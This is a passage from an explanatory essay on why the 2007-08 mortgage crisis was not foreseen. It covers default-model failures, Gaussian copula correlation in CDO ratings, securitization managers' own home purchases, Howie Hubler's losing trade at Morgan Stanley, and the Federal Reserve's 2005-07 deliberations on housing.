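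One weakness of the loan models was that they assumed a borrower with a given credit score would be as safe in 2006 as in 1999. Rajan, Seru and Vig tested this assumption in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), with a default model similar to those the rating agencies used. The figures here come from that 2009 draft, and a journal published the article in 2015.

Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000, using the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then used it to predict which loans made from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults for every year. It predicted a default rate of about 6 percent for 2004 loans, but the actual rate was 13.9 percent. For 2006 loans, its prediction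 was 25.5 percentage points too low. Refitting the model with loans made up to 2005 reduced that error to 15.1 points.

They blame a change in the information lenders collected. A loan officer can learn things that don't appear in a data file, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or whether the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information, and call data such as a credit score hard information. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to collect both, but one that sells the loan gets paid only for what the buyer can verify, so it stops collecting soft information. Borrowers whom a loan officer would once have turned away then get loans, and the average borrower with a given credit score becomes riskier.

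The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Lenders turned about 35 percent of subprime loans into bonds in the earlier period and about 70 percent in the later one. In 1997 the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained only 3 percent of the variation in interest rates, which suggests that lenders were using other information. By 2006 these two measures explained almost 50 percent. The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments or little documentation, for whom soft information matters most. When Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to the earliest low-documentation loans and tested it on those from 1999 and 2000, before the change, the average error was close to zero.

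This is an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical relationship can break down when people change their behaviour. Economic theory thus explains why a purely statistical forecast failed. The missing knowledge was a practitioner's, but Burry did not have it either. The prospectuses he read contained hard information, and he could infer only indirectly, from the loosening terms, that lenders had become less careful.

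Falling house prices could account for some of the errors, so Rajan and colleagues added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, and also refitted the model with newer loans. About half of the error remained. This was in effect a test of a conditional forecast, and the result suggests that such forecasts could be much too low even with the right house prices. The test was severe, though, because a state average doesn't show the towns where prices fell most, and a model fitted mainly to years of rising prices has little data on the effect of a fall. Lehman's table was more accurate, but it forecast total losses on a pool, not defaults within two years.

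Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization was the main reason default models failed. They used loans of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016, including years when banks had almost stopped securitizing loans without government backing. Their models still predicted badly for loans from other years, and a machine-learning method did no better than the traditional kind. They argue that the link between a borrower's details and later default is unstable because incomes and house prices keep changing unexpectedly. Fitting the traditional model to a mixture of good and bad years helped, but it made little difference to the machine-learning one. If they are right, the models used during the boom had a common problem that arose at an unusually bad time, though changes in lending could still have made it worse.

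### Default correlation

A CDO analyst needed to know how likely the mortgage bonds in a CDO were to fail together. According to Foote and colleagues, analysts estimated this from past market data, including the prices of default insurance on BBB tranches, rather than from a model of house prices and borrowers. If the prices of insurance on two tranches tended to rise together, they inferred that the tranches' risks were correlated.

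One tranche might do better than another, but large numbers had never failed at once, so past data showed low correlations between them. However, the data came from years without a national fall in house prices. The record of insurance prices was also short, since dealers had agreed on a standard swap for mortgage bonds only in June 2005. Foote and colleagues suggest that the method came from the first CDOs, which held corporate debt. Past correlations between corporate bonds have been a good guide to later ones, even during the crisis.

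Suppose a CDO holds 100 tranches of equal size, each with a 20 percent chance of being wiped out, and its AAA holders lose money if more than 30 fail. If the failures are independent, about 20 tranches usually fail, and more than 30 fail only 0.6 percent of the time. If all the tranches depend on one fall in house prices, either none fail or all do, and the AAA holders lose everything 20 percent of the time.

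The 20 percent is the combined probability of Lehman's two worst scenarios. Both concern national house prices, so either would hit the weakest BBB tranches of most pools at the same time. Anyone who had applied Lehman's mortgage forecast to a CDO of such tranches would have seen that its AAA bonds had roughly a one in five chance of failing.

### The Gaussian copula

Banks and rating agencies commonly handled correlation with a formula called the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, it gives each bond a score made up of a common factor, which affects every bond in the CDO, and a private factor, which affects only that bond:

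*X*ᵢ = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Z*ᵢ

Here *X*ᵢ is the score of bond *i*, *M* is the common factor, *Z*ᵢ is the private factor, and *ρ* is the correlation, between 0 and 1. A computer draws *M* and each *Z*ᵢ at random from a bell curve, which is what "Gaussian" refers to. A bond fails if its score is below a threshold set by its assumed chance of failure. For a 20 percent chance, the threshold is −0.84. The computer repeats the draw thousands of times and counts the failures in each run.

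If *ρ* is 0, only the private factors matter and the bonds fail independently. If *ρ* is 1, they all have the same score and fail together. For the CDO in the example, the formula gives approximately these results:

| Correlation | Average number of failures | More than 30 fail | More than 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.6% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 20 | 15% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 23% | 6% |
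| 1 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

A higher correlation between defaults leaves the average loss unchanged but makes very good and very bad outcomes more common. AAA holders lose money only in the very bad ones. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 makes a loss for them more than twenty times as likely, so a small error in the correlation can make the rating badly wrong.

With a high enough correlation, the formula describes a nationwide collapse well, so it seems unfair to blame the formula itself, as some accounts of the crisis do. The problem was that analysts had no good way to find the right correlation. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, points out that nobody can observe correlation directly. Some of the people he interviewed came to treat it as a real thing they could trade, while others suspected that it was a product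 of inadequate models.

The rating agencies used the simulation to decide how much of a CDO could be AAA. They set a maximum chance of failure, which at Fitch was 0.08 percent over seven years, and then found the loss on the CDO's assets that only that share of the runs exceeded. If that loss was 30 percent, the other 70 percent of the CDO could be AAA. No agency had nearly enough history to check an estimate of something that happens once in 1,250 runs, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the assumptions.

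### What happened to the AAA tranches

The AAA tranches of mortgage bonds and of CDOs depended on the same loans, but investors lost principal far more often on the CDO tranches. Among AAA tranches created in 2006, according to Foote and colleagues, investors lost principal on fewer than 10 percent of those from mortgage bonds without government backing and on about 90 percent of those from CDOs built out of such bonds. Losses on CDOs often passed through the AAA tranches into the "super-senior" ones, which ranked even higher and which the issuing banks had often kept.

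The AAA mortgage bonds held up because the tranches beneath them were nearly large enough to absorb the losses of a disaster. In the New Century deal from 2006, those lower tranches made up 20.65 percent of the pool. A pool loss of 22 percent would have cost the AAA holders less than 2 percent of their principal, even without the surplus interest, but would have left a CDO of BBB tranches worthless.

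The mortgage bonds look worse when judged by downgrades than by missed payments. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, a study of ratings in 2007 and 2008, counts more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that had been AAA. A large share of the AAA mortgage bonds from 2006 lost their rating, but most of them went on paying. Their market prices also fell. The ABX index for AAA subprime tranches dropped about 45 percent in the eight months from July 2007, so an investor who had to sell could lose heavily on a bond that later paid in full.

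Issuers paid the agencies to rate both mortgage bonds and CDOs, but the CDO ratings were much worse. These payments, which some people blame for the bad ratings, cannot be the whole explanation because they do not account for this difference.

### Ratings more generous than the model

The agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three main agencies, which they do not name. The detailed figures come from their 2009 draft.

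They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model allowed to be rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. On average, the model allowed 63.4 percent and the agency rated 75.5 percent AAA. The agency raised the share in 84 percent of cases, and it added the most where the model allowed the least. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6 percent and the agency added 26.8 percentage points.

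Griffin and Tang found that the good reasons an agency might have for overriding its model, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance, explained almost none of the differences. CDOs with larger additions also suffered more severe downgrades later, which suggests that the additions did not reflect useful knowledge. This result counts against the view that judgement generally improves on a formal model, although the people making these judgements worked for a company that wanted the business.

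Less visibly, the agency also gave AAA ratings to tranches that met only its published limit for AA. Before April 2007, these made up more than nine in ten AAA tranches. After allowing for this and the additions, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. In the draft, they estimated the resulting overvaluation at $86 billion for the whole sample.

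Competition may explain some of this. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same CDOs. The agencies often disagreed considerably about default correlation, but they usually approved AAA tranches of the same size. An agency was more likely to approve a larger AAA tranche than its model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions.

For CDOs made of mortgage bonds, however, the model did more harm than the agency's departures from it. The agency's additions to the AAA share were smallest for CDOs of asset-backed securities, which were mostly mortgage bonds. They averaged 8.1 percentage points and brought the AAA share to 79.8 percent, so the model alone would have allowed about 72 percent. Cordell and colleagues' figures imply that these CDOs lost about 65 percent of their value. If they had all been one large CDO, its AAA holders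 would have lost about 57 percent with the additions and about 52 percent without them. The looser limit made a further difference of only a few points.

### Two departments with different methods

Mortgage analysts knew that a fall in house prices would destroy BBB tranches. MacKenzie tried to find out why this knowledge did not spread to CDO analysts, who sometimes worked for the same company. He conducted 87 interviews, 29 of them before the crisis, with people who built, traded, modelled, rated or regulated these securities. He checked their accounts against technical manuals, agency reports and the trade press of the time.

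He found that mortgage-bond analysts and CDO specialists had learned to worry about different risks. The American market for mortgage bonds developed around loans with a government guarantee, so investors could ignore default. Their main risk was that borrowers would repay early when interest rates fell, and investors would have to reinvest the money at a lower rate. Early repayment remained a central concern even when banks began to sell bonds without a guarantee, and investors even considered subprime bonds better than ordinary ones on this risk. CDO specialists had always concentrated on default, and their main subject became correlation, which mortgage-bond analysts had no explicit concept of.

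When CDOs of mortgage bonds appeared, the mortgage group at each of the three main agencies rated the bonds, and the CDO group took those ratings as given and analysed the CDO much like any other. This was convenient, but a rating doesn't show what would cause a bond to fail. A bond that would fail if a local factory closed can have the same chance of failing, and so the same rating, as one that would fail if national house prices fell. A CDO of a hundred bonds of the local kind is fairly safe, but a CDO of a hundred that depend on national prices is not. The mortgage group's model contained the information needed to tell the two kinds of bond apart, but the letter grade it passed to the CDO group left that information out.

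The division of labour also created an opportunity for profit. Suppose a CDO buys $100 million of BBB-minus bonds that pay 2.05 points above LIBOR, as in the New Century deal. It earns $2.05 million a year above LIBOR. If $80 million of its own bonds are AAA and pay 0.34 points above LIBOR, the average in Griffin and Tang's sample, the CDO pays their holders about $270,000 a year above LIBOR. That leaves nearly $1.8 million a year for the investors in the other $20 million, the manager and the bank. MacKenzie calls this arbitrage, a profit from two different valuations of the same risk, and argues that banks built these CDOs mainly to exploit it.

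In his account, the CDOs also pushed out the investors who had traditionally bought the lower tranches of mortgage bonds. Those investors bore the first losses and had paid close attention to risk, so lenders had needed to satisfy them. The CDOs that replaced them bought largely according to ratings. The departure of these practitioners very likely made careless lending easier.

MacKenzie concedes that it is very hard to separate honest habit from cynical calculation, and he does not claim that everyone acted in good faith. Foote and colleagues also leave the question open. Employees who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or their colleagues may not have listened. During the boom, mortgage analysts at UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while the bank issued and invested in CDOs made of such tranches. By June 2008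 UBS had lost $38.2 billion on mortgages, more than any other bank except Citigroup.

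## Mortgage professionals who did not see the crash coming

If closeness to the mortgage market gave people foresight, those who built, priced and traded mortgage bonds should have had the most. Their conduct at work is poor evidence of what they believed, because someone who expected a crash might have kept selling bonds to earn the next bonus. Cheng and colleagues therefore examined what these people did with their own homes.

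### The homes of 400 securitization managers

Their study, published in 2014, starts with the list of people who registered for the securitization industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. From this list they drew 400 people who worked on mortgages, mostly vice presidents, senior vice presidents and managing directors. They left out top executives because middle managers were closer to the loans, and they took extra names from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as AIG, Countrywide and Lehman Brothers.

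The researchers compared these managers with two other groups of 400. The first group was stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also earned bonuses, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The second group was lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The researchers matched them to the managers by age and location to represent well-off people in general.

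Public records showed which homes these 1,200 people bought and sold between 2000 and 2010. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, even for people who work in finance, so owners have good reason to think about where prices are going. A manager who expected a crash could have sold a home between 2004 and 2006, although moving is expensive and nobody can time a peak exactly. A worried manager could at least have avoided buying more property, so the researchers counted purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive ones. They left out first homes because people often buy those when they reach a certain age or start a family.

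The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners in each group:

| | Managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

In 2005 the managers sold less than either of the other groups, and they bought more in all three years. They made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005, after adjusting for age and for already owning several homes. That is the only gap in purchases in the three years that is clearly too large to be chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the managers were not cautious than that they were unusually eager to buy.

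The researchers also estimated how each person would have done by keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000, and found that all three groups would have been better off. Trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts, but the difference between the managers and the lawyers could have been due to chance.

### Which managers bought more

The managers bought homes most eagerly where the bubble was largest. In Los Angeles, house prices rose by more than 170 percent between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 40 percent. Among homeowners in Southern California, managers made about 22 more purchases per 100 people a year than analysts in 2004 and 2005. Around New York, where the boom was milder, the gap was about 5.5. The Californian comparison includes only 52 people, so the exact size of the gap there is unreliable, but there is no sign that a more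 obvious bubble made managers more careful.

More tellingly, managers who worked for issuers of mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse on their own housing trades than managers who worked for investors. If the issuers' managers had known that they were selling bad bonds to ignorant buyers, they should have been the first to protect themselves. Managers at firms whose shares fell most in the crisis, such as Lehman and Countrywide, also did 6.7 points worse than those at firms whose shares held up best, such as Wells Fargo and BlackRock. Managers at firms that were more optimistic about housing seem to have been more optimistic about their own homes too.

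### Did they just want nicer houses?

People buy homes to live in, and a banker with a large bonus might want a beach house even if its price is likely to fall. The managers also had a larger increase in income to spend. Among those who bought homes, average income rose 37 percent for the managers and 16 percent for the analysts from 2000–2003 to 2004–2006.

This is a serious objection, and concentrating on second homes and moves to bigger houses does not fully answer it, since both can be luxuries. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of what the buyers expected. Managers who foresaw a housing crash should also have foreseen smaller bonuses and bought cheaper homes relative to their current income. But the average price the managers paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, much as it did for the analysts. The managers' median fell slightly, however, and the figures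 are noisy because they come from mortgage applications, which probably understate bankers' pay.

The managers' later home sales are better evidence. Someone who buys a house for pleasure, knowing that it may lose value, should intend to keep it, but in 2007 and 2008 the managers sold homes they had bought during the boom much more often than the other groups did. Much of the difference came from managers who had lost their jobs, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last. Managers who bought second homes were also more likely than analysts to choose apartments, although their second homes were no farther away than the analysts'. Some were probably investments to rent out.

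There is also little sign that the managers protected themselves by putting less of their own money at risk. Their typical mortgage stayed near 80 percent of the purchase price throughout, and they did not favour states where lenders cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

These results make it hard to believe that the average manager expected a national housing crash. They are much weaker evidence of what managers expected from subprime loans. A manager could have thought that borrowers with poor credit in inland California would default while a house in Connecticut kept its value. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they could not see whether managers had bet against housing in other ways, such as by shorting homebuilders' shares. A few people like Lippmann could also have expected the crash without changing the average much, and anyone who had left the industry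 in alarm before 2006 was probably not at the conference.

### The real estate lawyers

A 2012 draft of the study had a smaller sample of 207 managers but also included 81 real estate lawyers, who knew the housing market through their work but were not parties to the deals. Cheng and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2010 these lawyers' housing trades did 2.6 percentage points better than the managers' and 2.3 points better than those of other lawyers.

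The draft argues from this result that the crash was not simply unforeseeable bad luck. It suggests that the real estate lawyers were less exposed to groupthink because they watched the market without depending on it. If that is right, practical knowledge of a market does help, provided the person is not too involved in it.

The evidence for this is thin. The clearest difference is that none of the roughly 23 real estate lawyers without a home bought one in 2004 or 2005, whereas about five would have done so at the rate of the other lawyers. Two of them bought in 2006, when prices peaked, which is close to the rate for other lawyers. The group does not appear in the main text of the 2014 article, and the finding needs a larger sample before anyone relies heavily on it.

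### How Howie Hubler lost billions on a correct view

Howie Hubler, a bond trader at Morgan Stanley, did see that subprime bonds were in danger. His desk bet against them but still took a loss that Lewis, quoted in Time (2012), called the largest by any single trader in Wall Street history.

In Morgan Stanley's *Q4 FY2007 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2007), the bank's finance chief, Colm Kelleher, explained the trade. The desk had bet against about $2 billion of low-rated subprime securities. The bet cost money every year until the bonds failed, and according to LitCharts, Hubler was under pressure to show a profit. To cover the cost, the desk took on the risk of about $14 billion of the safest tranches of CDOs built from BBB subprime bonds. According to a trade-press report, *More subprime writedowns at Morgan Stanley*, the desk expected these tranches to provide reliable income even if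 the subprime market declined.

The second position was so much larger than the first because protection on AAA tranches was very cheap. At illustrative premiums of 2.5 percent a year for BBB bonds and 0.36 percent for AAA tranches, a trader who buys protection on $2 billion of BBB bonds pays $50 million a year and has to sell protection on about $14 billion of AAA tranches to earn it back. Any trade of this kind requires a much larger position in AAA tranches than in BBB bonds.

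Suppose that the CDOs held the same kind of bonds that the desk had bet against, and that their AAA tranches had a cushion of 40 percent beneath them. The outcome then depends on how much of their principal the BBB bonds lose:

| BBB bonds lose | Gain on the $2 billion bet | Loss on the $14 billion | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.4bn | nothing | +$0.4bn |
| 40% | $0.8bn | nothing | +$0.8bn |
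| 50% | $1.0bn | $2.3bn | −$1.3bn |
| 60% | $1.2bn | $4.7bn | −$3.5bn |
| 80% | $1.6bn | $9.3bn | −$7.7bn |
| 100% | $2.0bn | $14.0bn | −$12.0bn |

The trade makes money if some BBB bonds fail and others survive. Once losses pass 40 percent, each further percentage point earns the desk $20 million on its bet but costs it about $233 million on the AAA tranches, so the profit is gone by 44 percent. The desk had unintentionally bet against a severe decline in subprime bonds while betting on a moderate one. "We went short," Kelleher said in *Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch reveal billions more subprime damage*, but losses went beyond the expected range and "we ended up being long".

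Actual losses accelerated in much the same way. Morgan Stanley (2007) reported that its top-ranking tranches of such CDOs lost $2.2 billion in the nine months to the end of August 2007 and another $3.4 billion in the next two months. In a version of the statement on its website, the bank put its net subprime exposure at the end of August at $10.4 billion, the most it could lose if every loan defaulted and nothing was recovered. It wrote off $7.8 billion on its subprime trading positions over the next three months. The chief executive, John Mack, said the bank had earlier chosen to hold the position rather than pay to get out, because it believed its hedges were adequate.

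Euromoney's *The big short by Michael Lewis* gives Hubler's loss as $9.4 billion, but that was Morgan Stanley's total for the quarter and includes $1.6 billion on other mortgage assets. According to Shortform's *Howie Hubler*, Hubler had sold $4 billion of the protection to Lippmann at Deutsche Bank. Morgan Stanley also owned Eisman's firm, FrontPoint, which Euromoney says made about $1.5 billion by betting against mortgages.

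Hubler seems to have known the market well enough to see that BBB bonds were weak, but he misjudged default correlation. The outsiders at Cornwall Capital bought protection on CDO tranches only slightly less senior than the ones his desk was insuring.

### Bear Stearns executives and their own funds

Bear Stearns was involved in every part of the subprime business, from making loans to turning them into bonds and collecting borrowers' payments. When its two subprime hedge funds ran into trouble in June 2007, the bank had to put in money to protect their investors. Foote and colleagues emphasize that these investors included the bank's own executives. The executives would probably have withdrawn their savings if they had expected the funds to collapse.

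Federal prosecutors charged the funds' two managers, Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin, with telling investors they were confident when they were privately worried. They also accused Cioffi of moving $2 million of his own money, about a third of his stake, out of one fund. A jury acquitted both men in 2009. Even on the prosecution's account, the managers became alarmed only in the spring of 2007, after the ABX had plunged, and Cioffi left most of his money in the fund. The episode is reasonable evidence that they did not foresee the crash in 2005 or 2006, but weaker evidence that they were honest with investors once it had begun.

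### The case against the "inside job"

Foote and colleagues cite the Bear Stearns funds as part of their argument against the popular story that mortgage insiders knew the loans were bad, hid this from borrowers and investors, and kept the fees while others took the losses. If that were true, insiders should have made money overall.

Many mortgage professionals lost heavily. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 both turned subprime loans into bonds and owned companies that made the loans. They were Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, HSBC, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan. The largest gains went to outsiders such as Paulson.

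Foote and colleagues also argue that there was little to hide. Besides the prospectuses, issuers published monthly figures on every loan in a pool, including whether the borrower was behind on payments. Even Goldman Sachs's Abacus CDO came with a list of the bonds it referred to. A buyer could look up the loans behind each bond and estimate how the CDO would perform if house prices fell.

They add an argument from economic theory. Suppose someone advertises a 1995 Oldsmobile for $1,500 and says it has done about 90,000 miles, but the odometer is broken. A sensible buyer knows the seller may be lying and offers much less, or walks away. If investors could not tell how carefully lenders had checked borrowers, they were in a similar position and should have paid less for mortgage bonds. Subprime lending should then have shrunk, but it boomed.

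Investors also knew that lenders could pass questionable loans on to them. A housing journalist had warned as early as 1990 that this was happening to unsuspecting investors, and the *Wall Street Journal* discussed the risk in 2005. Foote and colleagues conclude that investors bought the bonds because they expected house prices to keep rising. If prices rise, the lender recovers its money even from a borrower who lied about his income, so careful checks matter less. Borrowers and bankers mostly shared this optimism, so Foote and colleagues group people by what they expected house prices to do rather than by how close they were to the market.

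The pattern of winners and losers is less clear-cut than this suggests. The largest banks will tend to have the largest losses in dollars, whatever they knew. Some insiders won, including Lippmann, and some outsiders lost, including the German bank IKB, which took the other side of Paulson's bet in Abacus. Hubler fits the proposed division particularly badly, since he bet against subprime but lost by trusting the AAA tranches of CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission likewise reports that the greatest CDO losses fell on firms that "had believed their own models" and kept the top tranches. That supports Foote and colleagues' view that insiders made an honest mistake, but insiders were partly mistaken about CDOs, not only about house prices.

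### False data and bad incentives

The used-car argument depends on buyers knowing what they cannot check. Investors who bought a loan coded "stated income" knew that nobody had verified the income, but they had less reason to doubt a report that the borrower lived in the house or had no second mortgage. Griffin, who co-wrote the study of CDO ratings, tested such claims with Gonzalo Maturana in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (2016). They found that many securitized loans had hidden second mortgages, inflated appraisals or owners who did not live in the house, and that these loans defaulted more often.

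If a buyer borrows $160,000 against a $200,000 house, its price can fall by 20 percent before he owes more than it is worth. If he has also borrowed the other $40,000 from a second lender, any fall in price leaves him owing more than the house is worth. An investor who relies on public data that omit the second loan will underestimate the risk, however carefully he reads them.

However, misreporting probably cannot explain most of the shock to investors. Lehman's analysts used the industry's data in August 2005, and their scenario for falling house prices still came close to the eventual losses. Part of the problem was also visible, since Lippmann showed clients in his presentation how common second mortgages outside the pool had become. False data better explain why some pools and lenders did so much worse than others. They may also explain part of the error that remained in default models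 after Rajan and colleagues had allowed for house prices.

Incentives raise a separate objection. Insiders' firms lost the most, but this is weak evidence about what the individuals thought, because employees do not bear all of their bank's losses. Suppose a trader earns 5 percent of each year's profit and sells protection that brings in $50 million a year. After three quiet years the trader has made $7.5 million. If the position then loses $2 billion, the bank is down by about $1.85 billion, while the trader loses a job but keeps the bonuses. The trader could therefore have reason to make the trade without believing it was safe.

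In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues review evidence for and against the view that bad incentives for top executives caused the crisis. Lucian Bebchuk and others found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman cashed out large amounts of performance-based pay between 2000 and 2008, although neither firm survived. But Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis. If bad incentives at the top had been the main cause, those banks should have done better.

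There is better evidence that incentives affected the quality of lending. Benjamin Keys and others studied borrowers with credit scores around 620, a cut-off that lenders widely used. Borrowers just above and just below that score should be almost equally safe, yet loans to those just above it were 10 to 25 percent more likely to default. The usual explanation is that lenders could sell these loans more easily and therefore checked the borrowers less carefully. Expectations about national house prices cannot easily explain a jump in defaults at one score.

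Each side therefore explains some behavior better than the other. Optimism about house prices explains why bankers bought second homes at the peak and why investors knowingly accepted undocumented loans. Bad incentives and false data explain why lenders became careless, and why Deutsche Bank could keep selling CDOs while its own trader disparaged the bonds inside them. These problems also made each other worse, because a lender has even less reason to check a borrower if everyone expects the house to gain value.

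Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot identify why the managers failed to see the danger, but that the way banks paid them may have been one reason. A manager whose income depended on the housing boom had a motive to believe it would last, and may have sincerely believed this when buying a second home.

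## Economists and central banks before the crash, and crisis models since

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had no mortgage bonds to sell and no bonuses tied to the housing boom. They could also draw on practitioners. The Fed employed about 500 economists and 2,500 supervisory staff, according to *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015). Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, releases transcripts of its meetings after five years, so we can read what its members and staff forecast at the time.

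### The June 2005 debate on house prices

On 29 June 2005 the Federal Open Market Committee heard five staff presentations on housing. The slides are in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005). Joshua Gallin, a Fed economist, compared house prices with rents, much as an investor compares share prices with dividends. From the mid-1980s to 1997 a house cost 20 to 22 times its yearly rent, and by late 2004 it cost about 27 times. He concluded that housing might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent.

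Gallin had little historical evidence to draw on. The highest earlier ratio was just over 24, in 1979, and real prices fell by about 7 percent over the next three years. Warnings were clearer in individual cities. New York's ratio was 16 percent above its long-run level in 1989, just before real prices there fell by 16 percent. In early 2005, it was 21 percent above that level, and Miami's was 64 percent above its own.

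He also showed three forecasts of real house prices for the end of 2006. A basic model using recent prices, incomes and interest rates predicted continued growth of about 4 percent a year, while the staff's official forecast was growth of about 1 percent. A model that assumed prices would move back towards their usual relation to rents predicted a fall of nearly 2 percent a year, which was the right direction but only a gentle decline.

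Richard Peach of the New York Fed was less worried, and thought much of the boom could reflect better houses and sound fundamentals. From 1997 to 2004 the standard house-price index rose 32 percent relative to family income, but an index of new homes that held size and quality constant rose only 14 percent. However, builders put most new homes where land is cheap, so his preferred index probably understated the boom.

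A third economist, Andreas Lehnert, examined the risk to lenders. Interest-only loans in securitized pools had grown from $54 billion to $296 billion in two years. Even so, he calculated that a 30 percent fall in prices would leave about 35 percent of borrowers owing more than their house was worth, down from 43 percent in September 2003. The improvement came from the boom, so it would disappear if prices returned to their earlier level. In his slides, Lehnert also described the mortgage pools as "exceptionally transparent", and Foote and colleagues made a similar argument after the crash.

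The committee members disagreed as much as their staff did. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed suggested, half in jest, that houses might be too cheap. *The FOMC Debates the Housing Bubble in 2005* (Calculated Risk blog, 2011) reproduces the remarks of Jack Guynn of the Atlanta Fed, who called parts of Florida a bubble or near bubble. Developers in Miami were building or planning 61,000 condominiums, eight times as many as in the previous decade. Guynn's bank supervisors called this "an accident waiting to happen". These practitioners had a good view of the local market, but they worried mainly about loans to developers rather than home mortgages, and Guynn did not expect a national crisis.

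Some governors came closer to identifying the real danger. Golub and colleagues quote Susan Bies asking where market discipline would come from if lenders passed their riskiest loans to investors, and Mark Olson wondering whether those investors would be "the last to recognize the risk". By the end of the meeting, Bies was no longer very concerned, because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

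The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005) record the official conclusion that house prices might be somewhat too high, but that nobody could reliably measure by how much. The committee believed that banks were in good condition and that securitization had moved much of the mortgage risk to other investors. It thought that using interest rates to correct a possible mispricing was very unlikely to help.

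### What a 20 percent fall was supposed to do

John Williams of the San Francisco Fed used the Fed's main economic model to simulate a housing bust. He assumed that by the end of 2007 house prices would be 20 percent below the path the staff expected. This would cost households $3.6 trillion, or 30 percent of a year's national output. He then added a loss of consumer confidence and, in the third scenario, a rise in long-term interest rates.

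The results below assume that the Fed followed the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate according to inflation and spare capacity in the economy.

| Scenario | Highest unemployment after 2005 | Lowest interest rate after 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices 20% below forecast | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| The same, with weaker consumer spending | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| The same, with higher long-term rates | 6.1% | 1.2% |

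Unemployment in the staff's ordinary forecast was about 5.25 percent, so the worst scenario added less than one percentage point. If the Fed acted early, unemployment rose almost not at all in the model. Williams thought the possible housing bubble was half as large a problem as the stock market had been in early 2000, though he warned that the Fed had less room to cut rates this time.

Unemployment reached 10 percent in late 2009. House prices fell further than Williams had assumed, but this accounts for only part of the error. If the effect on unemployment grows in proportion to the fall in house prices, doubling the assumed shortfall to 40 percent would give unemployment of about 7 percent.

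The Fed's economists took a large fall in house prices seriously enough to simulate it, but they badly underestimated the damage it would cause. Their price forecasts were also too optimistic, though better forecasts would not have fixed the simulation. Lehman Brothers' analysts, by contrast, estimated the damage roughly correctly but misjudged the probability of such a fall.

During the presentations, Glenn Rudebusch, also of the San Francisco Fed, listed a severe financial crisis among the reasons a central bank might try to deflate a bubble. But nobody had a model that could quantify that possibility, so the figure the committee saw, about 6 percent, did not account for it.

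### "Likely to be contained"

Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Alan Greenspan as Fed chairman in early 2006, predicted "a relatively soft landing in housing" that March, according to MPR News' *Documents show how Fed missed housing bust* (2012). By June he was more cautious and called the slowdown a correction in asset prices, which was hard to forecast. He thought in January 2007 that the worst outcomes had become less likely, according to CNNMoney (2013).

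The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 20–21, 2007* (2007) is the transcript of the committee's next meeting, held after the ABX had plunged. William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, reported that subprime had deteriorated faster than he had expected and that the losses had probably not peaked. But he saw few signs of trouble spreading to other mortgages or to corporate debt. Frederic Mishkin, a governor and academic economist, thought the media had "overplayed" the subprime problem. Bernanke still expected housing to stabilize around the middle of the year.

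He was puzzled that subprime had affected the stock market at all. He put the money at risk from defaults at about $50 billion, tiny compared with the value of American shares. That estimate was much too low. Cordell and colleagues put the write-downs on CDOs alone at $420 billion.

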